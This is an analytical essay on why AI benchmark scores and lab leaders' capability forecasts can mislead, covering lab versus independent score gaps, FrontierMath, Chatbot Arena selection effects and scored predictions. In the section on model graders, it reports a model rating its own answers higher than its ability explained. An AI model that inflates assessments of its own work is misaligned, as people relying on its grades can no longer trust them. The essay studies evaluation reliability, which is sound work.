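A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. GPQA Diamond, for instance, has 198 multiple-choice science questions at graduate level. A tester sends the model each question with some instructions, called the prompt, then extracts the answers and calculates the share that are correct.

Even this simple test leaves room for choice. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks and collects results, compared four widely used programs for GPQA Diamond. All four used different prompts, and their settings for the randomness of the model's answers ranged from 0 to 1. Those choices turned out to matter little. When the institute varied them for one model, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%, which could have been chance. A score of *p* on *n* questions has a standard error of about

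√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

or 2.8 percentage points for a score of 80% on 198 questions. Luck alone can therefore move a score by 5 points.

Tools matter much more when the model has to carry out a long task. A "scaffold" or "harness" is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with a more powerful one. Both figures are correct, and both were measured by the Arc Prize Foundation, which created the test.

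A developer also decides how many attempts to allow. A model with a 25% chance of solving each problem will score 25% with one attempt per problem, but 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, if a problem counts as solved when any of four attempts succeeds. A larger computing budget usually raises scores too, because the model can think for longer. OpenAI's launch post for Astra had a disclaimer that scores "are the maximum at any effort".

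Some benchmarks use a second model to grade the answers. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, had 11 models grade one another's conversations. Average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.72 depending on the grader and from 0.33 to 0.63 depending on the model being tested, so the choice of grader affected a score about as much as the choice of model. The weakest model also gave itself 12.9 points more than its ability and its general leniency as a grader would explain.

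Outside testers also make mistakes, which tend to lower scores. They often access a model through another company's servers, which may cut answers short or return errors that count as wrong answers. When Epoch first ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on a mathematics test, it had to mark 21 of 290 problems as incorrect because the connection kept failing. A lab's score can exceed an independent one because the lab knows how to run its own model.

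### Do independent testers get the same numbers?

Epoch AI compared developers' published GPQA Diamond scores with its own. It took the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight labs, all released between 2023 and 2025. For each it calculated

*z* = (developer's score − independent score) / standard error

and treated a gap as significant if *z* was above 1.96 or below −1.96, which chance would produce 5% of the time.

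| Model | Developer's score (%) | Independent score (%) | Gap (points) | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 0.53 |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 0.62 |
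| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | −1.00 |

None of the gaps is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. The figures rule out large exaggerations, but with standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a lab could have added 4 to 6 points to its score without creating a significant gap. Mistral hadn't published a score, so the table uses one from a third party that the company endorsed. The developer's score was higher for six of the other seven models, and the average across all seven was 1.1 points in the developers' favor. Seven coin tosses would give six or more heads about one time in sixteen, so this is at most a hint of a small bias.

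The comparison may also be too lenient, because most of the standard error of 2 or 3 points comes from which 198 questions happen to be on the test, and the labs used the same questions. Comparing the answers one by one would reveal smaller gaps but would require the labs' own records. The general agreement has at least one clear exception, from an older model. Anthropic reported 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, whereas Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings but could not identify which ones.

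A larger comparison found more overstatement. Sam Donahue, a fellow of the research programme SPAR, matched developers' scores with independent scores for the same model on the same benchmark. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) reports that the developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average across 194 pairs (95% confidence interval 3.51 to 6.55).

A caption on the project's method page, SPAR's *How We Built This*, evidently misstates the mean gap. It describes a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the overall mean, but 0.2 is the gap for a single pair, in which the developer of MiMo-V2-Flash reported 83.7% on GPQA Diamond and an independent tester measured 83.5%. It lies far outside the confidence interval, and Donahue (2026) repeats the figure of 5.0 in *About This Project*.

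Donahue could pair only a small share of the scores. His three sources held 7,699 scores, 2,492 of them from developers. The 194 pairs use 388 scores, or 5% of the total, and include about 8% of the developers' scores. Only 15 of more than 400 benchmarks had enough data to compare. The pairs are also unlikely to be typical, because outsiders prefer to test prominent models on popular benchmarks, where developers should expect to be checked.

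Donahue found an average gap of 5 points, while Epoch's figures imply about 1. One likely reason is that Epoch used a single simple multiple-choice test, while Donahue's benchmarks included others on which settings probably matter more. Donahue tried to keep only pairs with the same settings, and used a language model to judge this where the records were incomplete, as they usually are. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined 180 cases in which both a developer and an outsider had reported a model's result on a benchmark. On average, the outsiders disclosed 17% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers disclosed none. Donahue's own review of his method also found 27 problems, including a bias towards certain versions of models.

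The 5-point gap therefore combines any misreporting with differences in how labs and outsiders ran the test. Random differences would roughly cancel out over 194 pairs, so they wouldn't explain why the labs' scores are higher. Labs may choose flattering settings, or outsiders may fail to run the models in a way that shows their full ability, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

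Most published results can't be checked against a second source. Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 of them and found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party. That party is often an outsider rather than the model's developer. But developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Agents now attract much of the commercial excitement, and scaffolds affect their results most, so outside checks are scarcest where a lab has both motive and opportunity to make its model look better.

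### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved slightly over 25% of them, while other models solved less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). In April 2025 Epoch, which had created the benchmark, tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released by then and found that it solved about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*).

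OpenAI hadn't made up its higher figure. The results it published in December also included a lower score that matched Epoch's, as Business Ghana noted, but most people heard only the higher one.

The two tests differed in at least three ways. OpenAI had announced a preview version, and OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had since optimised the model to be cheaper and more generally useful, according to Candid.Technology. The Arc Prize Foundation also found that the released version did significantly worse than the preview on its reasoning tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. OpenAI may also have given o3 a better scaffold or more computing time. It probably used an early set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

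The change of problems probably explains only part of the gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. Suppose all 180 went into the later collection of 300, from which Epoch removed ten to publish as examples. Even if o3 had solved all ten, its other 35 correct answers would give it 12% on the remaining 290 without any of the added problems. It would be very odd for o3 to solve none of those, unless they were much harder. So the version of the model, the scaffold or the computing budget probably explains much of the gap. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out a similar gap for the smaller o3-mini, for which OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch measured 11%.

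According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned the first 300 FrontierMath problems and had access to all the solutions except those to a planned set of 50. Epoch AI needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know OpenAI was involved. Epoch AI later acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access "has diminished confidence" in the results of OpenAI's models.

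OpenAI had access to the solutions and could have trained on them, but there is little sign that it did. A model that had memorised the answers should have scored far more than 10% when Epoch tested it. The conflict of interest damaged trust, but no one has shown that it distorted the score.

The benchmark itself had a larger fault, errors in 42% of its problems, which Epoch addressed in a second version released in June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones out of the original 350. Scores rose across the board, but the rankings changed little, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A model that correctly solves a misprinted problem gets no credit, so for a year and a half the test had understated what models could do. Epoch had also given models a reasoning budget that was often too small, until it raised the budget tenfold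 in November 2025. Independent evaluation removes a developer's incentive to exaggerate, but it can still produce large errors.

Scores have since risen so far that the dispute over o3 looks minor. By January 2026 Epoch AI had measured 38% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the main part of the test. In June, on the corrected version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on the main part and 88% on Tier 4, a group of especially hard problems. Anthropic had no access to the problems, so its result shows that a lab can do well without the answers. In September OpenAI reported 97.6% on Tier 4 for Astra, which is consistent with solving 40 of the 41 unpublished problems in the group.

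The December 2024 announcement was thus misleading about the model customers would get, but anyone who concluded from the correction that AI was still poor at mathematics made a bigger mistake. OpenAI's figure was 15 points higher than Epoch's, and models improved by that much within about a year.

### Choosing which results to publish

An audit that repeats a published test can't detect the tests a lab ran and didn't publish. Chatbot Arena offered a rare view of them. On this website, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, such that a lead of *d* points means winning a share of

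1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of contests. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million Chatbot Arena contests involving 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that a few large companies had privately tested many versions of their models and published only the score of the version they released. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it launched Llama 4.

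This is the optimizer's curse from the models of selection, applied to a leaderboard. Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of the same model, which scored 1069 and 1054. The first score had a margin of error of 27 points, which implies a standard error of about 14. The highest of 27 random draws lies about 2 standard errors above the average, so the best-scoring of 27 equally good versions would appear some 28 points better than it was. It would appear to win 54% of contests against the other versions, when its true rate was 50%.

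Arena, the site's operator, disputes the size of the effect. It calculates a boost of about 11 points after 50 private versions and 3,000 votes, which increases the share of contests won by less than 2 percentage points. It says this boost disappears as people vote on the released model, and that any company could test privately under a policy it published in March 2024. Arena is probably right that luck alone doesn't lift a model far up the table for long. But newspapers and investors pay most attention at the launch, before new votes have corrected the score.

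Private testing may also help companies train their models to do well on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data, it won 49.9% of comparisons on a related benchmark, up from 23.5% with no Arena data. Arena objects that this benchmark has only 500 prompts and uses a model as judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this. Their count of private models doesn't depend on their opinion of Arena.

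Meta did more with Llama 4 than choose the luckiest version. In April 2025 it entered an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, which scored 1417 and came second. The version that developers could download came 32nd, according to Skila AI. Meta denied reports that it had artificially boosted its results. But The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His account calls for some caution because he was leaving on bad terms, but the two rankings support it.

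Llama 4 Maverick passed Epoch's GPQA audit. The 2.8-point gap between Meta's published score and Epoch's could have been due to chance. If Epoch had used only this kind of audit on every lab in 2025, it would have missed the clearest known case of manipulation.

Arena has since tightened its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a company that wants a score before releasing a model publicly to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. The score stays preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. Companies may still test several versions privately.

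Labs can also choose how to compare their models with rivals. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024) found that OpenAI reported a score of 88.7% for GPT-4o on a general knowledge test, using a prompt that asked the model to reason step by step, but had tested rival models without that prompt. Under the same conditions as its rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. A caption disclosed OpenAI's prompt but not that the other models were tested without it. Anthropic had earlier compared Claude 3 Opus with year-old scores for GPT-4, although a better version of GPT-4 was on sale. Chan still thought that specific claims about scores were almost always correct, which agrees with Epoch's audit.

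The same freedom can make a dangerous ability look smaller. Chan describes a study in which OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five stages of planning a biological weapon. Experts did better with the model at all five. OpenAI treated the stages as five separate tests and corrected for the number of tests, which cuts the usual 5% threshold for significance to 1%, and reported no significant effect. Chan argues that the stages were parts of one task and that the combined improvement was significant. The correction is a standard precaution against false alarms, so OpenAI may not have meant to understate the risk. But the result is what one would expect from a company that benefits from high scores in ordinary skills and low scores in dangerous ones.

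The results a lab publishes can change even on launch day, as they did when OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026. Forlini compared archived copies of the announcement and found that Astra's reported rate of invented answers went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The score OpenAI reported for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath's Tier 4 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Those scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers out of 41, so the initial drop of nearly ten points came from four problems.

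Some of the changes favoured OpenAI's rivals, including higher scores for two Anthropic models on a medical test. OpenAI said it made the changes to give its best estimate of each model's performance. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are normal because labs are still settling the version and settings. The researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that labs can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers for marketing. Both explanations could be true, and readers of the post could not tell which changes were corrections. Forlini notes, however, that OpenAI would like to be seen as having the best models before it goes public.

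### The Erdős problems

Some of the boldest claims don't involve a benchmark. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Bloom replied that the post badly misrepresented what had happened. His site marked a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Weil deleted his post, and his colleague Sébastien Bubeck, who had made a similar one, acknowledged that the solutions came from the existing literature.

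Searching the literature that well was useful, but Weil had announced a different ability. The mistake looks more like eagerness than an attempt to deceive, since any specialist could expose it and one did almost at once. A similar claim about a less public list might have gone uncorrected for much longer.

Similar claims soon became true. An OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, with an 18-page proof. Researchers later translated the proof into 1.2 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Bloom has estimated that AI had solved three to five important and difficult Erdős problems by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

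For that benchmark, Bloom picked 68 important problems that nobody had solved. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 a problem. Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. With repeated attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five, or 7%. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in only one of three.

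A company that announced only the five proofs would be telling the truth, and each proof would be a real contribution to mathematics, but readers would also need to know about the 63 failures and the cost to judge how likely the model was to solve the next problem. Epoch AI notes that AI companies have produced the most impressive results in mathematics and disclosed little about the attempts behind them. Leaving out the attempts matters less for a proof than for a forecast or a score, because a correct proof is correct however many attempts it took.

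### From a score to real work

Even a perfect audit of scores would not show how much a model helps its users. Chan points out that test designers prefer questions that are easy to mark, while many users want open-ended writing or advice. A programming test may check that the code runs but not whether a colleague could maintain it. OpenAI found that training an early model, InstructGPT, to follow instructions lowered its scores on some benchmarks, although people preferred its answers. A score can therefore understate a model's usefulness as well as overstate it.

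Researchers measure this gap in other ways. METR, for instance, estimates how long a task models can complete and has run a trial of how much AI speeds up programmers. The comparisons by Epoch and Donahue don't measure it, because they set one score beside another on the same test. Donahue says his method can't detect whether a model has trained on the questions, and Epoch's would have the same problem. If a model has memorised a test, the lab and the independent tester will get the same inflated score.

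The audits also don't establish whether booms make labs exaggerate more. The models in Epoch's audit date from 2023 to 2025, the Arena data are from 2024 and 2025, and Donahue's data were collected in March 2026. Leading labs had plenty of money throughout. The audits therefore estimate *a*, the average bias in the test for distortion, but not *b*, the effect of funding conditions. Donahue found no significant difference between American and Chinese labs, but he didn't record how badly any of them needed money.

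A researcher could add the dates of funding rounds to Donahue's pairs and check whether a lab's scores were higher shortly before it raised money, but the data would reveal only a large effect. His confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.8 points for the average of all 194 pairs. If half the pairs came from the months before a funding round and half from other times, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. Labs would have to add roughly 3 points to their scores before funding rounds for the effect to be distinguishable from chance.

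## Capability forecasts scored against what happened

An auditor can rerun a benchmark but can test a forecast only once, on the date it names. Lab leaders usually make forecasts in interviews and seldom define their terms, so a forecast's score often depends on how one reads it. The deadlines for three of the best-known forecasts have now passed.

### Amodei on code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code "in three to six months". He said it might be writing essentially all code in twelve months. The deadline for 90% fell between June and September 2025.

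He didn't say whose code he meant. That October he said the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When his interviewer asked whether AI was writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, he said it was on many teams, but "not uniformly". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, drew on conversations with Anthropic employees and put the company-wide share nearer 50%. That estimate covered merged code, which is code that engineers have added to a shared code base. Including scripts that were run once and thrown away might have brought the share close to 90%.

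Later figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Fortune (2026) for other businesses, EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), and Rojas's *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (2026). GitHub is the largest website for sharing code, and a pull request is a proposed change to a project.

| Date | Where | What the figure counts | AI's share |
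|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Anthropic | Merged lines, outside estimate | About 50% |
| Autumn 2025 | Google | New code | 50% |
| January 2026 | Most other businesses | Code | 20% to 40% |
| April 2026 | Google | New code | 75% |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Merged lines, company's count | More than 80% |
| September 2026 | GitHub | Pull requests that agents started | More than 40% |

Amodei's forecast did not come true on time, even at Anthropic. But the share of Anthropic's code written by AI rose from a few per cent in early 2025 to more than 80% fourteen months after he spoke. The company thinks this figure is conservative, partly because other software generated some of the remaining lines. The forecast was therefore probably less than a year late within Anthropic. It remains unmet for programmers in general, and the GitHub share was only 17% as recently as March 2026.

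One miss of this kind is weak evidence of bias. Redwood Research reads Amodei's wording as roughly a 65% chance of success within six months, which leaves 35% for failure. To compare two forecasters, one can take

log₂(*p* / *q*)

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. Someone who had given failure a 75% chance would gain log₂(0.75 / 0.35), or 1.1 bits, on Amodei. That should make an observer about twice as inclined to trust the sceptic as before. Ten independent misses in a row would multiply the sceptic's advantage by about 2,000.

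Redwood Research was more troubled by what Amodei said afterwards, because he had an incentive to imply that his forecast had come true. It advises readers to trust precise claims in Anthropic's formal safety documents over casual remarks by the company's leaders. A later example supports this advice. In January 2026 the Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). Four months later the company's own count was just over 80%. The informal claim was again the more impressive one, though much of the difference probably comes from what each figure includes.

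Even an accurate figure for the share of code written by AI is weak evidence of how much faster the work goes. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One possible reason, given in METR (2026), is that AI produces a lot of code nobody would have bothered to write before, which is perhaps 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. If all the additional code at Anthropic were like that, useful output would have risen to between 1.35 (1 + 7 × 0.05) and 2.4 (1 + 7 × 0.2) times its 2024 level.

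At the same event in 2025, Amodei acknowledged that he could be wrong, saying it was possible that he was "high on my own supply". He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is respectable for a ten-year forecast, but it is at least twice as long as the three to six months he had allowed in his forecast about code.

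### Altman on agents

In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and materially change what companies produce. Newport judged in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that this forecast had failed. Agents were good at programming, but general-purpose agents were poor. ChatGPT Agent, for example, once spent fourteen minutes trying to choose an option from a menu on a property website.

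Surveys of companies mostly support Newport. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives, and nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Software companies should have felt the effect first. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools at different times, and found that agents raised coding productivity more than they raised software output. Colleagues had to review all the new code, reviews took longer, and a larger share of the changes needed revision.

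Most people who heard Altman's forecast took it to mean a much bigger change than what happened, and on that reading it was wrong. A defender could point to the words "may" and "first", and Altman didn't say how many companies would change. If one executive in ten noticed an effect, some agents had arguably joined some workforces. The forecast came true in that narrow sense, but read that way it predicted very little.

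Altman did better on science. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he wrote that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". By August 2026 AI had solved several important Erdős problems, and in November it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. He may even have been too cautious. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him in September 2025 as expecting that in "another couple of years" AI could plausibly make discoveries that people couldn't make on their own, and the Riemann proof came fourteen months later.

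Newport's article was also only partly right. He was correct about 2025, but he went on to conclude that nobody knew how to build digital employees. Within nine months, agents were opening two fifths of the pull requests on GitHub. Someone who judged Altman's forecast wrong in January 2026 and ignored later developments would now understand agents less accurately than someone who had believed him.

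### Musk on intelligence

In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", according to The Irish Times (2024). His guess depended on the supply of electricity and hardware keeping up. BusinessLIVE (2024) quotes a looser version from the same interview, "probably next year, within two years". The deadline was the end of 2025 or, at the latest, April 2026.

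Whether Musk's forecast was wrong depends on what "smarter" means. Computers have been better than people at chess for decades, but no system was better at practically all mental tasks by either date, since the agents of 2025 struggled with ordinary websites. An article from the University of Sydney objects to the idea of AI "surpassing" people, which assumes that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. The objection is fair, but it doesn't make the forecast correct. Musk was comparing AI with the smartest human, and few of his listeners would have thought he meant only mathematics or programming.

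Musk has since moved the date. At Davos in January 2026, he said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year and no later than the next, according to Lokmat Times' *Elon Musk forecasts AI will be smarter than all of humanity collectively*. He had put the milestone about 20 months away in April 2024, and he now put it 11 to 23 months away. Both times, he predicted that AI would exceed all of humanity combined in five years. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, had already noted that Musk often predicts things will happen sooner than they do, especially for products he sells. The dates he promised for driverless cars were also too early.

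### Were the misses about money?

All three men made their forecasts close to a funding round. xAI announced a $6 billion round the month after Musk's forecast, Anthropic announced a $3.5 billion round a week before Amodei spoke about code, and OpenAI announced a $40 billion round less than three months after Altman wrote about agents. This timing is weak evidence that fundraising influenced the forecasts, because the labs have been raising money almost continuously since 2023. A forecast picked at random would probably also fall close to a funding round, and there is hardly any period without fundraising to compare it with.

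Lists of failed predictions don't settle the matter either. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* collects 44 from 1950 to 2025, including six by Musk and two each by Amodei and Altman. Only two of the 44 were too pessimistic. But the list includes only misses, so it can't show how often anyone was right. It also favours optimists' mistakes, because people who think AI will never do something rarely attach a date to that prediction. More than half the entries date from before 2016, so people were setting AI deadlines too early long before the present boom. Several are by Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, university researchers who competed for grants but had no shares to sell.

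Amodei gave a reason why forecasts should depend on funding. When asked what could stop AI's progress, he named a stock-market fall large enough to leave the labs short of capital. Investors would stop believing that the technology would advance, and the lack of capital would then keep it from advancing.

### People with less at stake

Every autumn the State of AI Report makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and a year later it publishes its own grades for them. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. Nathan Benaich, who produces the report, invests in AI start-ups, so the grading isn't disinterested, but his income depends much less on any one prediction than a lab's fundraising does on its reputation.

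The yearly grades allow a crude check for the effect of the boom. Predictions from 2018 to 2022 scored 59%, and those from 2023 to 2025, during the boom, scored 55%. With 39 predictions in the earlier group and 30 in the later one, the difference has a standard error of up to 12 points, so it is too small to distinguish from chance. A hit rate also doesn't show whether the wrong predictions were too high or too low. According to the report, most of its misses were a matter of timing, such as its 2023 prediction that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. It also underestimated investors' interest in humanoid robots when it predicted that funding for them would tail off.

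Forecasters with no AI company to promote made larger errors, underestimating what AI would achieve. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, some of them experts in the subjects covered and the rest "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record on earlier questions about world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they gave to results that AI later achieved, including on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts).

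| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. Someone who believed the labs in 2022 would have made a more accurate forecast on this question.

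The tournament's forecasters were far too optimistic about green technology, which counts against the possibility that the sharp fall in share prices in 2022 made them pessimistic about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen from renewable power in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million.

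Experts in both fields were more optimistic than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Specialists may be optimistic about their own field whether or not it is about to do well, perhaps because people choose to work on what they believe in. If so, the AI experts' accuracy in the table is weaker evidence of foresight than it appears. Four AI questions and two climate questions are too few to be sure, and the AI questions weren't independent, since one rapid improvement in language models drove most of the results.

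Across all 38 tournament questions that had resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend. Accuracy on these questions was not significantly correlated with beliefs about catastrophic risk by 2100, so a good record on benchmarks is little reason to trust a forecaster's judgment of that risk.

### Knowledge, incentives or selection

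The institute now repeatedly surveys a larger panel, LEAP. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, of whom 57 worked in industry, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy think tanks. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found no systematic difference between the four professions' forecasts, although the industry group should have stood out if working in the business inflated people's expectations. The leaders of the largest labs, however, publicly forecast much faster progress than the typical expert in any group.

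Three things could explain the gap between the forecasts of a few chief executives and those of nearly everybody else. The executives may know more, because a lab's leaders see unreleased models months before the public does, and most of the panel's industry members don't work at a leading lab. The tournament's results show that the majority can be wrong. Incentives may also sway the leaders' forecasts, because they raise the money and ordinary engineers don't. Selection could also play a part, since somebody who expected AI to take 40 years probably wouldn't have founded a company to build it in ten.

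These explanations make different predictions about people who change jobs. If incentives drive the optimism, it should fade when someone leaves. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, became a public critic of the company, and still expected very powerful AI sooner than most experts did. His case suggests that people can keep short timelines after they lose a salary that rewards them, though it doesn't show whether his views came from what he learned at OpenAI or what he already believed when he joined.

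Larger comparisons would be better. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked employees of AI companies and academic economists to forecast the same economic outcomes. But only repeated surveys of the same people can rule out selection. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's panel returned for the first time to a question from its opening round in the summer of 2025. If the institute recorded which panellists held shares in AI companies, it could check whether their answers moved with the share prices.

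### Revenue projections

Labs also give private forecasts to investors, who can compare them with the accounts a year later. In early 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's base case was revenue of $2.2 billion that year and $12 billion in 2027, or as much as $34.5 billion in 2027 if all went well. Anthropic's prospectus shows revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, more than twice the base case. In the first half of 2026 the company's revenue was $16.2 billion, more than the base case for all of 2027.

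OpenAI recently overestimated its revenue. Its annualised revenue in November 2026 was nearly 20% below its internal outlook, which implies an outlook of a little over $60 billion. Its projection of $200 billion for 2030 can't be checked yet. With one large underestimate and one moderate overestimate, there is no sign that labs regularly inflate the figures they give to investors. OpenAI's error was also smaller than those of railway forecasters in the 1840s, who missed by a third or more.

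Within weeks of each other, Anthropic told investors that it would probably take in $2.2 billion in 2025, and Amodei told a think tank's audience that AI would be writing 90% of code by September. Both forecasts could have been sincere if he expected customers to pay little for the code or to buy it from rivals. But the mismatch would count as a hint of strategy under Malmendier and Shanthikumar's test of stock analysts, which compares what the same person tells different audiences. The revenue forecast was the more cautious of the two and the easier to check. Managers like targets they can beat, so Anthropic may have deliberately given investors a low figure, and we can't assume it reflects what the company believed.

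### *AI 2027* and the length of tasks

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In early 2026 the project graded the scenario's forecasts for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, at which a year's predicted progress takes about 18 months. Most of the qualitative forecasts were on schedule. So forecasters with no shares to sell had also set their dates too early, though by less than Musk had.

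They then changed their minds more than once. By late 2025 Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading lab would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming, was late 2029. Three months later he had moved the date to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The project shortened its timelines slightly again in a later update, which also drew on AI companies' revenue and on estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. Using revenue is reasonable, since customers pay for what works, but it could let a boom distort the forecast, because a fashion for buying AI tools would raise sales before anybody knew whether the tools were worth having.

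The project's original model relied mainly on METR's "time horizons". METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same ones. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results and reads off the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If that length doubles every *d* months, it grows in a year by a factor of

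2^(12/*d*)

For some years the doubling time *d* was about seven months, which means the horizon grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. Anthropic's article of June 2026 put the recent doubling time at about four months, or a factor of 8 a year. On 20 November METR reported 3.6 months, or a factor of 10 a year, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and METR's November report found that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

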